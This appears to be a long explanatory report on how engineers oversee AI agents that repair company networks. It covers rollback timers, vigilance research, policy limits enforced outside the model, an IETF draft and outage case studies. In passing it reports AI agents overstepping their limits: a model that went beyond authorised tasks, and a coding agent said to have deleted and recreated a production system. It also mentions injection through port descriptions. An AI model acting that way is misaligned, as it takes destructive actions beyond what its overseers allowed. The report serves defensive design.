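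A better check compares everything that worked before the change with everything that works after it. Software outside the agent should run this check and send the confirmation. A company could also require a person to confirm. The agent would still act first, but its change would be reversed after ten minutes unless someone confirmed it. Under Baum and Laux's test of what happens when the person is absent, the engineer supervises the change itself but is a gate for making it permanent. That suits a risky change during office hours, but if the agent restored the third floor's Wi-Fi at night, the fix would be undone after ten minutes because nobody would be there to confirm it.

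Confirmed commit has other limits. If a colleague adds VLAN 50 while the timer runs, the reversal can remove it too, which is why Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration first. Each timer also covers only one device, so if a change spans both ends of a link and only one end reverts, the ends no longer match.

Confirmed commit is also optional, so an engineer has to know which devices support it before relying on it. The default timeout varies too. IP Infusion documents the standard 600 seconds for its switch software, while YumaWorks' *How to use the confirmed commit procedure in RESTCONF* gives 300 seconds for the same procedure over a related protocol.

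### How long the harm lasts

Unless someone vetoes it in time, every harmful change takes effect, and a supervisor can only shorten the harm. For a single bad change it comes to roughly

H = H₀ + r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_revert)

where H₀ is the part that no reversal can repair, r is the damage per minute, and the three times are those needed to notice the fault, decide what to do and restore the old configuration.

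Suppose the agent leaves out "add" on the building's link at eleven in the morning and 400 people lose their connection. An alert reaches the engineer after 4 minutes, the engineer needs 6 minutes to connect the alert with the agent's change, and the reversal takes 2. Leaving H₀ aside, the harm is 400 × 12 = 4,800 user-minutes, or 80 hours of lost connection. With other assumed times, the same mistake costs:

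| How the fault ends | Minutes | User-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer is watching the change | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 2,000 |
| An alert reaches the engineer on duty | 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 | 4,800 |
| Users ring the help desk | 25 + 10 + 5 = 40 | 16,000 |
| Nobody confirms, 600-second timer | 10 | 4,000 |
| Nobody confirms, 120-second timer | 2 | 800 |

The default timer does slightly better than the engineer who responds to an alert, and a shorter timer does better than the engineer who is watching. For mistakes that prevent confirmation, a company therefore gains more from a short timer than from a more attentive supervisor, provided the timer leaves enough time for a proper check.

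The formula also gives a rough estimate of the time lost to a veto period. If 60 people on the third floor are waiting for VLAN 30, a ten-minute delay wastes 600 user-minutes for every repair, good or bad, or 600,000 over 1,000 repairs. If 20 of those repairs are harmful and the supervisor vetoes all of them, the delay is worthwhile only if a harmful repair would have wasted more than 30,000 user-minutes on average. If the supervisor catches 30% of them, the threshold is 100,000. A veto period therefore makes little sense for urgent, local repairs. It suits changes that nobody is waiting for, such as removing unused VLANs, where even a day's delay does almost no harm.

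H₀ is the part that supervisors can easily forget, because a rollback restores settings and leaves everything that happened in the meantime. It cannot undo:

- leaked data. If a firewall rule exposes a customer database for four minutes, whoever copied the data still has it.
- secrets that the agent has written into a log or a support ticket. Someone has to replace them.
- dropped transactions. Payments, phone calls and file transfers that broke off do not resume when the link returns, and someone may have to work out which payments went through.
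- lost management access. Without a timer on the device, the rollback command is useless if nobody can send it, as engineers have found in real outages, and somebody has to travel to the switch.
- erased logs, unless a copy exists elsewhere. The engineer also loses the evidence for deciding what else to reverse.

Even an ordinary rollback can fail, and Enns includes a "rollback-failed" error for that case.

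The time to notice varies more than any other term in the formula. When 400 people lose their connection, somebody reports it within minutes. A firewall rule that lets in too much traffic prompts no complaints and may stay in place for months, so being able to reverse it in two minutes helps very little.

### Watching a network where nothing happens

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators in chemical plants and cockpits, whose job was much like that of a network engineer supervising an AI agent. The automatic system does the work, and the person watches and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both watching and taking over.

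Her case against watching rests on vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950. She concluded from them that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and a reliable agent is such a source. Making the operator keep a log does not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check the automatic system's decisions as they happen, because a company installs the system to decide faster and take more into account than the operator does. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

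Taking over is even harder, because skills fade without use and the knowledge needed for an unusual fault develops only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would lack. The same may be true of networks, where today's supervisors learned by typing the commands themselves.

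An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken by an alert at night has had no time to do this. If deciding takes 20 minutes instead of 6 in the earlier example, the harm increases from 4,800 user-minutes to 10,400.

Good alerts can spare people from watching the agent constantly, but somebody still has to notice when the alerts fail. Bainbridge wrote that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare events because people can't, but that operators won't reliably notice when the alarm itself stops working if it has worked for years. In a network, the alarm may depend on the same link that the agent has just cut. A partial remedy is for each site to send a regular signal to a system elsewhere, which raises the alarm when the signal stops.

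A warning about the agent's change could also be one of the many alerts that, according to Cisco's survey, organisations close without investigating. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps, and she wanted software to analyse the alarms first. For networks, an obvious step is to attach the agent's most recent changes on the affected path to each alert, which would reduce the time needed to decide as well as the time needed to notice.

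An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose an old script removes VLAN 30 from the uplink every night and the agent puts it back every morning. Users notice nothing, so nobody looks for the script until the agent is paused and users on VLAN 30 lose their connection. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system also monitor for unusual trends, and Cowen and Williams similarly want automation to inform its supervisor while it is compensating. In this example, an alert on the third identical repair in a week would be enough.

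Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and causes little disruption. Pausing a network agent usually causes little disruption because the switches keep forwarding traffic without it. It therefore makes sense for the agent's software to pause it whenever a check fails, without waiting for a person, provided the unfinished change also reverts.

Good alerts solve much of the vigilance problem but do little to prevent operators from losing skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. For a network team, this could mean repairing some faults without the agent and rehearsing others in a lab. She advised against making the automatic system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors at an approval gate avoid part of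 this problem because the gate blocks them, but a fault planted on a live network would be a real fault. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

### How many agents one engineer can supervise

Companies will want each engineer to supervise several agents. Robotics has a simple estimate for this, called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time that each round of attention takes. One robot then occupies a share IE / (IE + NT) of the person's time, and the number of robots that one person can handle is the inverse of that share:

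fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE = NT / IE + 1

The "plus one" is the robot that the person is attending to while the others run on their own. If a network agent can work for 20 minutes between checks and each check takes 4 minutes, the fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. The engineer spends 4 minutes on each of the other five agents and returns to the first as its 20 minutes end. If each check takes only 1 minute, the fan-out rises to 21, which can tempt engineers to give each agent only a quick glance.

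Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots one person can manage. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can actually work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The larger the gap between these two times, the fewer robots the person manages in practice.

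Neglect time is harder to estimate for a network agent than for a simple robot. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, the robot stops when it meets a tree, but a network agent with a wrong diagnosis may carry on, closing tickets quickly. A team may have to impose a neglect time, for instance by pausing the agent after three unreviewed changes.

The estimate does not hold for simultaneous faults, because it assumes that the agents need attention one at a time. Suppose six agents each look after one floor, and a switch that serves the whole building fails. All six need the engineer at once, and if each check takes 4 minutes, the last agent waits 20 minutes. With 60 people offline on each floor, the six waits add up to 3,600 user-minutes. The checks will probably take longer than 4 minutes, since the engineer first has to understand how the faults are connected. Agents that run on the same model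 can also cause simultaneous faults themselves, by making the same mistake on every floor. If no agent may wait longer than 4 minutes during a shared fault, one engineer can supervise only two agents instead of six.

### A repair at two in the morning

In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel, a chief technology officer at Extreme Networks, illustrates what he calls "Human-on-the-Loop" with an agent that finds a network problem at 2 a.m. and traces it to a misconfigured policy. Software around the agent checks that the proposed fix stays within set limits, and the agent applies it without notifying anyone. In the morning, a person reads a summary of the night's changes, with links to the logs and the agent's reasoning, and confirms that all is well.

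Measured against the four powers, the label overstates the reviewer's control. Nobody could have vetoed the change or paused the agent during the night, because nobody knew it was acting. Reversal and revocation were possible only in the morning. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which adjusts the system to prevent future harm. If the change did damage at 2 a.m., Nispel's reviewer is too late for real-time oversight.

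A reviewer who starts at seven can still supervise a change the agent made to the Wi-Fi settings of an office that is empty until eight, because a mistake can be reversed before it affects anyone. If the agent opened a firewall too far, the network has already been exposed for five hours by then, and the review is only an audit. Reversing the change may also be riskier by that point, because other people or agents may have made further changes that depend on it.

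Nispel's comparison with a second company supports this reading. There, an agent built in-house fixes a similar fault at 4 a.m. but also makes three other changes, which are broader than anyone intended and are not flagged in the logs. At both companies, a person looks at the logs in the morning and moves on, so the first company's overnight protection comes from the limits around its agent. Nispel is right to insist on those limits, but they belong to oversight from above the loop. His employer, Extreme, also has an interest in the argument, since it plans to release an always-on agent that works "without requiring constant human input" in the last quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Extreme Networks introduces Agent ONE for autonomous enterprise networking*.

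Engineers could properly supervise the 2 a.m. repair without staying awake. The agent's software could make the change as a confirmed commit, have a separate monitoring system test the network, and confirm the change only if everything that worked before still works. If the test fails, the device restores the old policy, the software pauses the agent, and the engineer on call gets a message, which would not happen on most nights.

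## Human-above-the-loop: goals and limits set in advance

A large network can need more repairs than its engineers can approve or even watch. In TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026), the analyst Roy Illsley expects companies to eventually want people out of the loop "because they're actually slowing down everything". Above the loop, engineers do most of their work before a fault occurs, and nobody may ever look at the configuration line that restores VLAN 30 to the third floor.

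### The office-floor fix with nobody watching

The engineers first state an intent. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), also known as RFC 9315, defines intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes that leaves open how to achieve them. The document comes from the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, and is not an IETF standard. One example of intent is that every private connection across the network should have a backup path at all times. Assigning an address to an interface or setting a firewall rule doesn't count as intent.

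For the office floors, the intent could be "staff on every floor can join the staff network and reach the services they use". The command that adds VLAN 30 is configuration. Clemm and colleagues use the term policy for what lies between the two, such as the rule "if VLAN 30 is missing from a floor's uplink, add it". The intent also lets the software recognise faults that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

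Suppose VLAN 30 disappears from the third floor's uplink on a Monday morning:

1. Monitoring software finds that laptops on the floor get no addresses, which conflicts with the intent, and starts the agent.
2. The agent reads the logs, finds the gap and submits a plan to add VLAN 30 to the port.
3. Separate software compares the plan with the limits that the engineers have set.
4. This software tries the change on a model of the network, to see whether the staff would regain service and whether anyone else would lose it.
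5. It saves the port's settings, makes the change and tests the floor. If a test fails, it restores the old settings.
6. It writes a record of all this.
7. At the end of the month, engineers read how many repairs the agent made, how many held and how many plans the software refused. They then decide whether to change the intent or the limits.

Clemm and colleagues describe the same arrangement as two loops. In the inner loop, the system observes the network and corrects it with no human involved. In the outer loop, which contains only the last of the seven steps, people adjust their intent after seeing the results.

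### A policy in plain words

For a company with 200 floor switches, the limits in step 3 might read as follows:

- The agent may change the 200 floor switches on the attached list, and no other device.
- On their uplinks, it may add VLAN 20 (phones), 30 (staff) or 40 (door readers). It may not remove a VLAN or change any other setting.
- It may change up to five switches at once, and it must wait until all five pass their tests before it changes another. It may change up to 20 switches a day.
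- It may repair a floor that has lost service at any hour. It may make other additions only between 20:00 and 6:00, and none during planned maintenance.
- It must stop and call the engineer on duty if a test fails, if it reaches the daily limit, if a switch needs a third repair within a week, or if a repair would need anything these rules don't allow. If it can't reach anyone, it may only observe.
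- The head of the network team owns these rules. They lapse after six months unless the team renews them.

The rule on hours is a compromise, because a mistake at night affects fewer people but fewer engineers are awake to fix it. The last rule requires somebody to reread the others.

### The parts that enforce it

The agent needs its own identity. If it logs in with an engineer's account, nobody can later tell its changes from hers, and cutting off the agent locks her out too. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture in which each agent can have its own credentials and access only to the tools and data it needs. The paper also recommends logging every decision and tool use.

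Permissions should expire as well. A login that works on one floor switch and lapses after an hour is of little use to anyone who steals it the next day. The login has to outlast the tests, though, or the software can't log back in to restore the old settings.

The policy allows only one kind of action, and the safest way to enforce that is to keep the agent from writing commands. In *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, Smith and Pai (2026) propose that developers write a fixed catalogue of actions and the company pick the ones its agent may use. On the third floor, the agent would submit the action "add VLAN", the port and the number 30, and the software would build the command from a template, so the agent could no longer leave out "add". The software discards any proposal that isn't in the catalogue, and a list of forbidden actions overrides the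 list of allowed ones.

The catalogue removes part of the agent's appeal, because the agent can still diagnose unforeseen faults but can only make repairs that someone anticipated. Jim Frey, another analyst in the TechTarget article, similarly complains that an earlier generation of products had fairly static rules that people had to change by hand. The limit seems worth accepting on a live network, because a wrong repair is most likely when the fault is unfamiliar.

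The caps limit the blast radius, which is the number of devices and users that a wrong change can affect. Suppose an old script removed VLAN 30, the staff network, from forty floors overnight, and a developer has just left out the word "add" when updating the template. The agent diagnoses the problem correctly, but its change cuts off the phones and door readers on the first five switches. The tests detect this, and the software restores the five switches, stops and calls an engineer. The other 35 floors still lack the staff network, but their phones work.

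This depends on the tests. If they check only whether laptops get addresses, all five switches pass, and so do the next five, because the same test fails to detect the same fault every time. The software then stops only at the daily limit of 20 switches. If the tests miss one faulty template in 20, a faulty template reaches an average of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.75 switches, though each one reaches either five or 20.

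The cap also delays good repairs. If testing each group takes ten minutes and each floor has 60 people, the second, third and fourth groups wait 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The total delay is 300 floor-minutes, or 300 × 60 = 18,000 user-minutes.

Configuration analysis can catch the faulty template before it reaches any switch. Tools such as the open-source Batfish read the devices' configuration files and calculate which traffic would get through. The software does this with and without the change and compares the results. On the third floor, the only difference should be that staff laptops can reach the DHCP server. If the change would also cut off the phones' connections, the software rejects it.

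A network digital twin is a simulated copy of the network that also takes in live data from it. Wu and colleagues want operators to try out complex configuration changes, software updates and new protocols on the twin first. A twin takes more work to maintain, but operators may also be able to use it to check things they can't learn from the configuration files, such as whether a link would be overloaded at noon.

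The tests after the change work as they do under supervision, except that no engineer is watching for problems they miss. Smith and Pai ask for fresh measurements, because stored ones can make a fault look repaired when it isn't. They also want the software to undo any change that didn't help, even a harmless one, so that failed attempts don't pile up in the configuration.

Finally, someone has to be able to reconstruct the decision from the record months later. For each change, Smith and Pai want to record the time, the measurements that triggered it, everything the model received and returned, the settings before and after, and the outcome. Companies would keep these records for at least a year by default. It makes sense to also record which version of the policy was in force, since the engineers may have changed it later. The agent must not be able to edit the record, so a copy should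 go to a separate system.

### Why the limits have to be outside the model

Smith and Pai want the agent's instructions to include the limits, because the model then makes fewer proposals that the software has to refuse and can explain why it is calling a person. But they also require the software to check every proposal, since an instruction only makes a forbidden action less likely. The consultancy Thoughtworks makes the same point in *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*, using the phrase "a wish, not a control" to describe telling a model not to reveal credit card numbers.

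OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

Even a model that follows its instructions can receive false ones. Agents read log messages and the descriptions people enter for each port, so an attacker who can write a port description can use it to try to steer the agent. Software that checks only the proposed action is not influenced by the description, however persuasive it is.

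Like an approval gate, the enforcing software has to hold the only login that can change the switches. It should also block a change whenever it can't determine whether a limit applies. For example, if it can't read the log of recent changes, it should count the agent's 20 changes for the day as used up.

Some companies use a second language model to judge the first. In the TechTarget article, Atindriyo Sanyal of Galileo, a company that Cisco bought in April 2026, warns that such techniques don't scale to millions of transactions. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he is selling a cheaper product. Limits like the ones above don't require a model, though, because ordinary code can do the counting.

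### The IETF draft

Smith and Pai's draft sets out rules in thirteen areas for agents that change network devices without approval for each action. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not endorsed it or made it a standard. The copy in the IETF's datatracker is the first version, from March 2026. It lists two expiry dates, in August and September 2026, both of which have passed.

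| Area | Main rules |
|---|---|
| 1. Human authority | People can stop or pause the agent at once, by several independent means |
| 2. Do no harm | When in doubt, the agent does nothing and calls a person; it also makes no changes while routers are recalculating their routes after a disturbance |
| 3. Management access | The agent never endangers the connections through which engineers reach the device |
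| 4. Minimum action | It takes the least disruptive step, on one target at a time, and attempts no repair whose later steps depend on earlier ones |
| 5. Bounded autonomy | It stays within hourly and daily limits, an allowed list and a maximum level of risk |
| 6. Transparency | It records every decision and action |
| 7. Reversibility | It prefers changes it can undo and makes others only for the most severe faults |
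| 8. Degradation | If it loses the model, its notifications, its storage or its measurements, it makes no changes |
| 9. Escalation | It calls a person in seven listed situations and does not simply retry afterwards |
| 10. AI-specific limits | The model only advises; an answer that the software can't read counts as a request for a person |
| 11. Startup | Repairs are off by default, and an operator has to change two settings to turn them on |
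| 12. Prohibitions | Ten actions stay forbidden even if the operator wants them, including free-form commands and deleting a section of the configuration |
| 13. Review | People review the rules before deployment, after incidents and major changes, and preferably every year; the agent may not draft amendments |

Under these rules, the agent probably couldn't repair the third floor by itself. The draft rates permanent changes as high risk, and by default an agent may only take low- or medium-risk actions on its own. The agent would have to open a ticket and wait for approval, which puts the engineer back in the loop. The company can raise that limit, but the third area is harder to get around because it forbids any change that could affect management access, and the uplink also carries the management VLAN. To allow the repair, a company would have to argue that its catalogue makes it impossible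 to leave out "add".

The draft may also be too loose, because its default limit of five changes an hour applies to each agent, and an agent works only on the device it runs on or is assigned to. If each of the 200 floor switches has its own agent, the agents could make 1,000 changes an hour without any of them exceeding its limit. They may all use the same model and make the same mistake, so a company also needs a cap on the total.

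Smith and Pai argue for doing nothing in doubtful cases because a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. That isn't obvious for the third floor. If an engineer would need 40 minutes to restore service for 60 people, an immediate repair saves 2,400 user-minutes. If the repair is wrong and the software undoes it after two minutes, those 60 people lose 120 user-minutes of phone service. On these numbers, the agent should try even if it is right only one time in twenty. Their argument is much stronger for changes that nobody can fully undo.

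### Mistakes that the limits allow

Suppose the company has rented the third floor to another firm, and an engineer removed VLAN 30 from the uplink on purpose. An employee who returns for some files opens a laptop there and gets no IP address. The agent adds VLAN 30 back, which extends the company's staff network into its tenant's office. No check catches this, because the switch is on the list, the setting is allowed, and every test passes once laptops on the floor get addresses again.

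Narrow permissions don't help here, because the agent used them exactly as the policy allows. In a talk reported in SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity argues that restricting an agent's privileges is easier than governing how it uses them, which nobody yet knows how to do. A company can at least record its reasons where the software will find them. Clemm and colleagues want one authoritative record of what people intend for the network. If the engineer had entered "no staff network on the third floor" there, the software could have blocked the repair.

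The stated goal can also leave out something that people want. An agent told to provide a strong Wi-Fi signal on the third floor might raise the power of the access points and interfere with the Wi-Fi on the fourth, which the goal doesn't mention. Some of the example goals from Clemm and colleagues include a limit. One is to maximize use of the network even if service levels drop, as long as they stay less than 20% below their historical average. Clemm and colleagues also expect the system to ask questions until a vague goal is clear. This helps when the software can tell that something is missing, but it may not catch an effect that nobody considered, such as the interference on the fourth floor.

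Two agents with sensible goals can undo each other's work. If the security team's agent removes VLANs that have been silent for eight hours, the network team's agent has to restore VLAN 30 every morning, as it did after the old script in the earlier example. Both agents' records show only successful changes. Smith and Pai's default limit of three changes per target per day would never stop this, but the policy above calls an engineer on the third morning, who still has to decide which goal should take priority. Clemm and colleagues propose that the system help people choose between conflicting intents, which it can do only if it has access to both.

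The model used for checking can differ from the live network. If it comes from last night's configuration files, it lacks this morning's changes. Someone may have moved a cable without recording it, or a software fault may make a switch behave differently from its manual. Wu and colleagues call the twin a "risk-free environment", which is true of the experiment, but applying its result to the live network still carries risk. Reading the port again just before execution catches some stale data, but errors in the model itself appear only on a live switch. Checking tools have let harmful changes through in real outages, so the company still needs its cap and its tests. The tests can miss the same things as the model. If the door readers are missing from the company's inventory, both will probably overlook them.

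Other problems develop too slowly for any single test to catch. Clemm and colleagues call it "intent drift" when a network that once met its goals gradually stops doing so. Drift is built into the example policy because the agent may add VLANs but never remove them. After two years, many uplinks may carry segments that their floors don't use, so a flood of faulty traffic in one segment would also reach floors that don't use it. Every monthly report would still show repairs that held. To notice the drift, reviewers have to compare the network itself with what they want from it.

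Engineers also have to review the repairs often enough. Even if the review catches every mistake, a mistake stays in place for about 15 days on average with a monthly review and six months with a yearly one. The review won't catch everything if the engineers read only a sample. If 2 of the month's 100 repairs were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of including at least one. The engineers would do better to pick out unusual cases, such as repeated repairs or changes on floors that hardly anyone uses.

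### Whether this is still oversight

Thoughtworks uses "human out of the loop" for the level at which people set policy and review outcomes weekly or monthly. Critics could fairly say that "above the loop" is a more flattering name for the same thing, because nobody sees a harmful change before it takes effect or is there to stop it. A company could claim human oversight of an otherwise unsupervised agent just by scheduling a monthly meeting.

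IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports a similar disagreement among security managers at a March 2026 conference. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx found it hard to consider removing people completely, given how immature security is at many organisations. David Boda of the building society Nationwide would not let an agent lead his defences today. But Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said her field relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour and prefers automated ones "that we can prove over time". All three were talking about defence against attacks, where minutes can matter more than in most network repairs.

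A strong argument for setting limits in advance is that a company can test them. Every night, it can submit a plan to change a forbidden switch, or a sixth switch while five are under test, and confirm that the software refuses. It can repeat this a thousand times without tiring anybody. Human approvers are much harder to test, and few of those in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. The engineers who write the policy also have more time to judge carefully. They can spend an afternoon discussing whether the agent may ever remove a VLAN, while an approver with a full queue may have only seconds. But if the engineers misjudge, their error applies to every repair.

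This level can therefore protect against actions outside the limits better than a person at an approval gate. But the critics are right that nobody judges whether a permitted action is wrong until the next review. How much this matters depends on how much harm the agent can do before then. Engineers can clear up a month of unnecessary VLANs on office floors in a day, but wrong firewall rules that the limits permit could expose the whole company within that month, so a review at the end of it would not be adequate oversight.

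Companies don't have to go this far to benefit from agents. Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen told TechTarget that organisations currently gain most from agents that support people's decisions. Companies that do go this far need reviewers with time to look at the network and authority to narrow the agent's limits. If the reviewers can only note the month's results, the critics' description is accurate.

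## What outages and agent tests show

Approval steps, automatic checks and rollbacks are older than AI agents, and some of the largest outages of recent years happened because such safeguards failed. Detailed accounts exist of the outages at Facebook in October 2021, the Canadian operator Rogers in July 2022 and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in October 2025. None of the three involved a language-model agent, so they are evidence about automated and approved changes in general, on networks far larger than an office building's. Press reports link a much smaller AWS interruption in December 2025 to a coding agent.

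### Facebook: a measurement that cut the backbone

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's data centres lost their connections to each other and to the internet. According to Facebook (2021), this happened during routine maintenance of the backbone, the company's worldwide fibre network, when a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity took down every connection in it. Facebook did not say whether a person or a program issued the command, or whether anyone approved it. Communications of the ACM asked for more detail about the audit tool, but the company had nothing to add.

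The audit tool that checks such commands should have blocked this one, but a bug in the tool let it through. A second automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, withdraw themselves from the internet when they can't reach a data centre. That is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but this time every site lost its connection, so all the DNS servers withdrew and nobody could find Facebook's servers.

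Engineers could not log in to repair the damage because both the normal network and the out-of-band network, a separate way in for emergencies, were down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of their internal tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Once the backbone was up again, engineers restored services gradually, as they had practised in drills, because a sudden surge in traffic and power use could have caused new failures. Facebook did not say how long the outage lasted, but BTW Media reports six hours and Data Center Dynamics seven.

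A human approver might not have helped much, because the command looked like a measurement and the tool that should have detected its effect had a bug. A supervisor could have noticed the outage at once but would have had no connection through which to reverse it. A change that undoes itself on the router, such as a confirmed commit, might have shortened the outage considerably if the routers supported it and the command counted as a configuration change, but neither detail is public.

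A company that lets an agent "read" freely and requires approval only for changes would have let this command through, because it would have counted as reading. The agent's login also has to be read-only. Regular tests with forbidden commands, like the nightly tests of policy limits, might have exposed the bug in the audit tool earlier.

### Rogers: five successes and a lower risk rating

On 8 July 2022, Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network. To tidy up the configuration, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass traffic to the core. The filter had limited the routing information that reached the core routers. Without it, they received more routes than they could handle and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including access to emergency calls. The outage lasted about 26 hours, although some services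 returned earlier.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecoms regulator published, explains why Rogers' checks did not stop the change. Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases succeeded, an algorithm lowered the sixth phase's rating to "Low", so staff no longer needed higher-level approval or a laboratory test. The audit of the change did not flag the deleted filter.

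The five earlier successes were weak evidence that the next phase would be safe. Even if every phase had been equally risky, a 45% failure rate per phase would still have produced five straight successes about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The phases also differed, and those that left the filter in place couldn't show what would happen without it. The same problem arises when a company gives an agent more freedom because its past changes went well.

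Staff needed about 14 hours, more than half of the outage, to find the cause because they could not reach the routers' error logs. Their management network depended on the core that had failed. Their phones did too, so Rogers had to send them SIM cards from competitors. Staff had also made several changes that night and did not know which one to roll back. In the duration-of-harm formula, the decision time was about 14 hours, compared with minutes in the office network examples.

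More human approval could have helped here, provided it came with the laboratory test. An approver who saw only the deletion of an apparently unnecessary filter might have approved it, as the audit did. A test on equipment that matched the real network would probably have shown the flood. Supervisors with a separate connection and a list of the night's changes could have shortened the outage by many hours.

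According to Xona Partners, Rogers could have prevented the failure by limiting the number of routes that each core router would accept. This would have been the surest protection because it did not depend on anyone's judgement of the change. Rogers has since added such protection, a separate management network and a new risk algorithm.

### Amazon Web Services: two programs and one address record

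The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Customers' software finds DynamoDB through DNS records, and AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of them automatically. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which addresses each record should contain. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the copies collided in the Northern Virginia region:

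1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the previous one. It then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to all the records.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its old check, overwrote DynamoDB's main record for the region with its outdated plan.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted this one. The record was now empty, and no Enactor could apply any further plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

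Nobody approved any of these steps individually. AWS's engineers had authorised the automation as a whole, which placed them above the loop until the record emptied. Their recovery went as follows:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's record becomes empty |
| 0:38 | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 2:25 | They finish restoring the records |
| 5:28 | The system that manages AWS's physical servers recovers |
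| 9:36 | Engineers switch off a faulty automatic response in the load balancers |
| 13:50 | Customers can start new virtual servers normally |
| 14:20 | AWS counts the event as over |

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the records in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted another 12 hours. Other systems had built up so much unfinished work that they could not catch up, and rolling back the original fault did not clear this backlog. The system that manages the physical servers kept timing out before it could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for this.

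Human-over-the-loop oversight helped with the load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers. Their automatic health checks misjudged healthy equipment as faulty and removed it from service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal almost three hours after monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and the connection errors stopped.

Human approval of each DNS change would have been impractical with so many records, and it could have made a collision more likely. The outdated plan was valid when the first Enactor checked it, and waiting for an approver gives a plan more time to become outdated after the check. Better limits would have stopped the failure at several points. For example, the Enactor could have checked the age of its plan before every write or refused to delete a plan in use.

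After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could repair them. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This limit resembles the example policy's rule that an agent may change only five switches at once.

### The AWS interruption linked to Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, failed in one of the company's 39 regions. The Financial Times later linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that, according to the newspaper, engineers let the agent make changes without oversight, causing a 13-hour outage. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the newspaper's information came from four unnamed people and that AWS never published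 its internal report.

Amazon disputes this account. It blames "misconfigured access controls", which it says could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited and says it received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Stack, Amazon told the newspaper that an engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected".

Both sides therefore describe access that was too broad, and they disagree mainly about whether to blame the AI. Amazon is right that a person or script with the same role could have done the same damage. But the role only determined which actions were possible, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose the destructive one.

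A repost of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also describes two approval steps. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation before each action by default. A second person normally has to approve changes too, but the engineers did not need that approval in this case. It is unclear what happened to Kiro's requests, though an engineer may have turned them off or approved them without reading them.

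A second approver might have prevented the deletion, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. As The Stack points out, the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. People often approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so giving the agent a separate login without permission to delete production systems would be more reliable.

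The case is much less well documented than the other three. A July 2026 copy of AWS's public list of post-event summaries has no entry for December 2025. Even if the newspaper's account is correct, the failure affected one cloud service, not the switches and firewalls of a company network. The case shows that an agent with an operator's permissions could plausibly cause an outage, but not how likely that is.

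### How often agents get network tasks right

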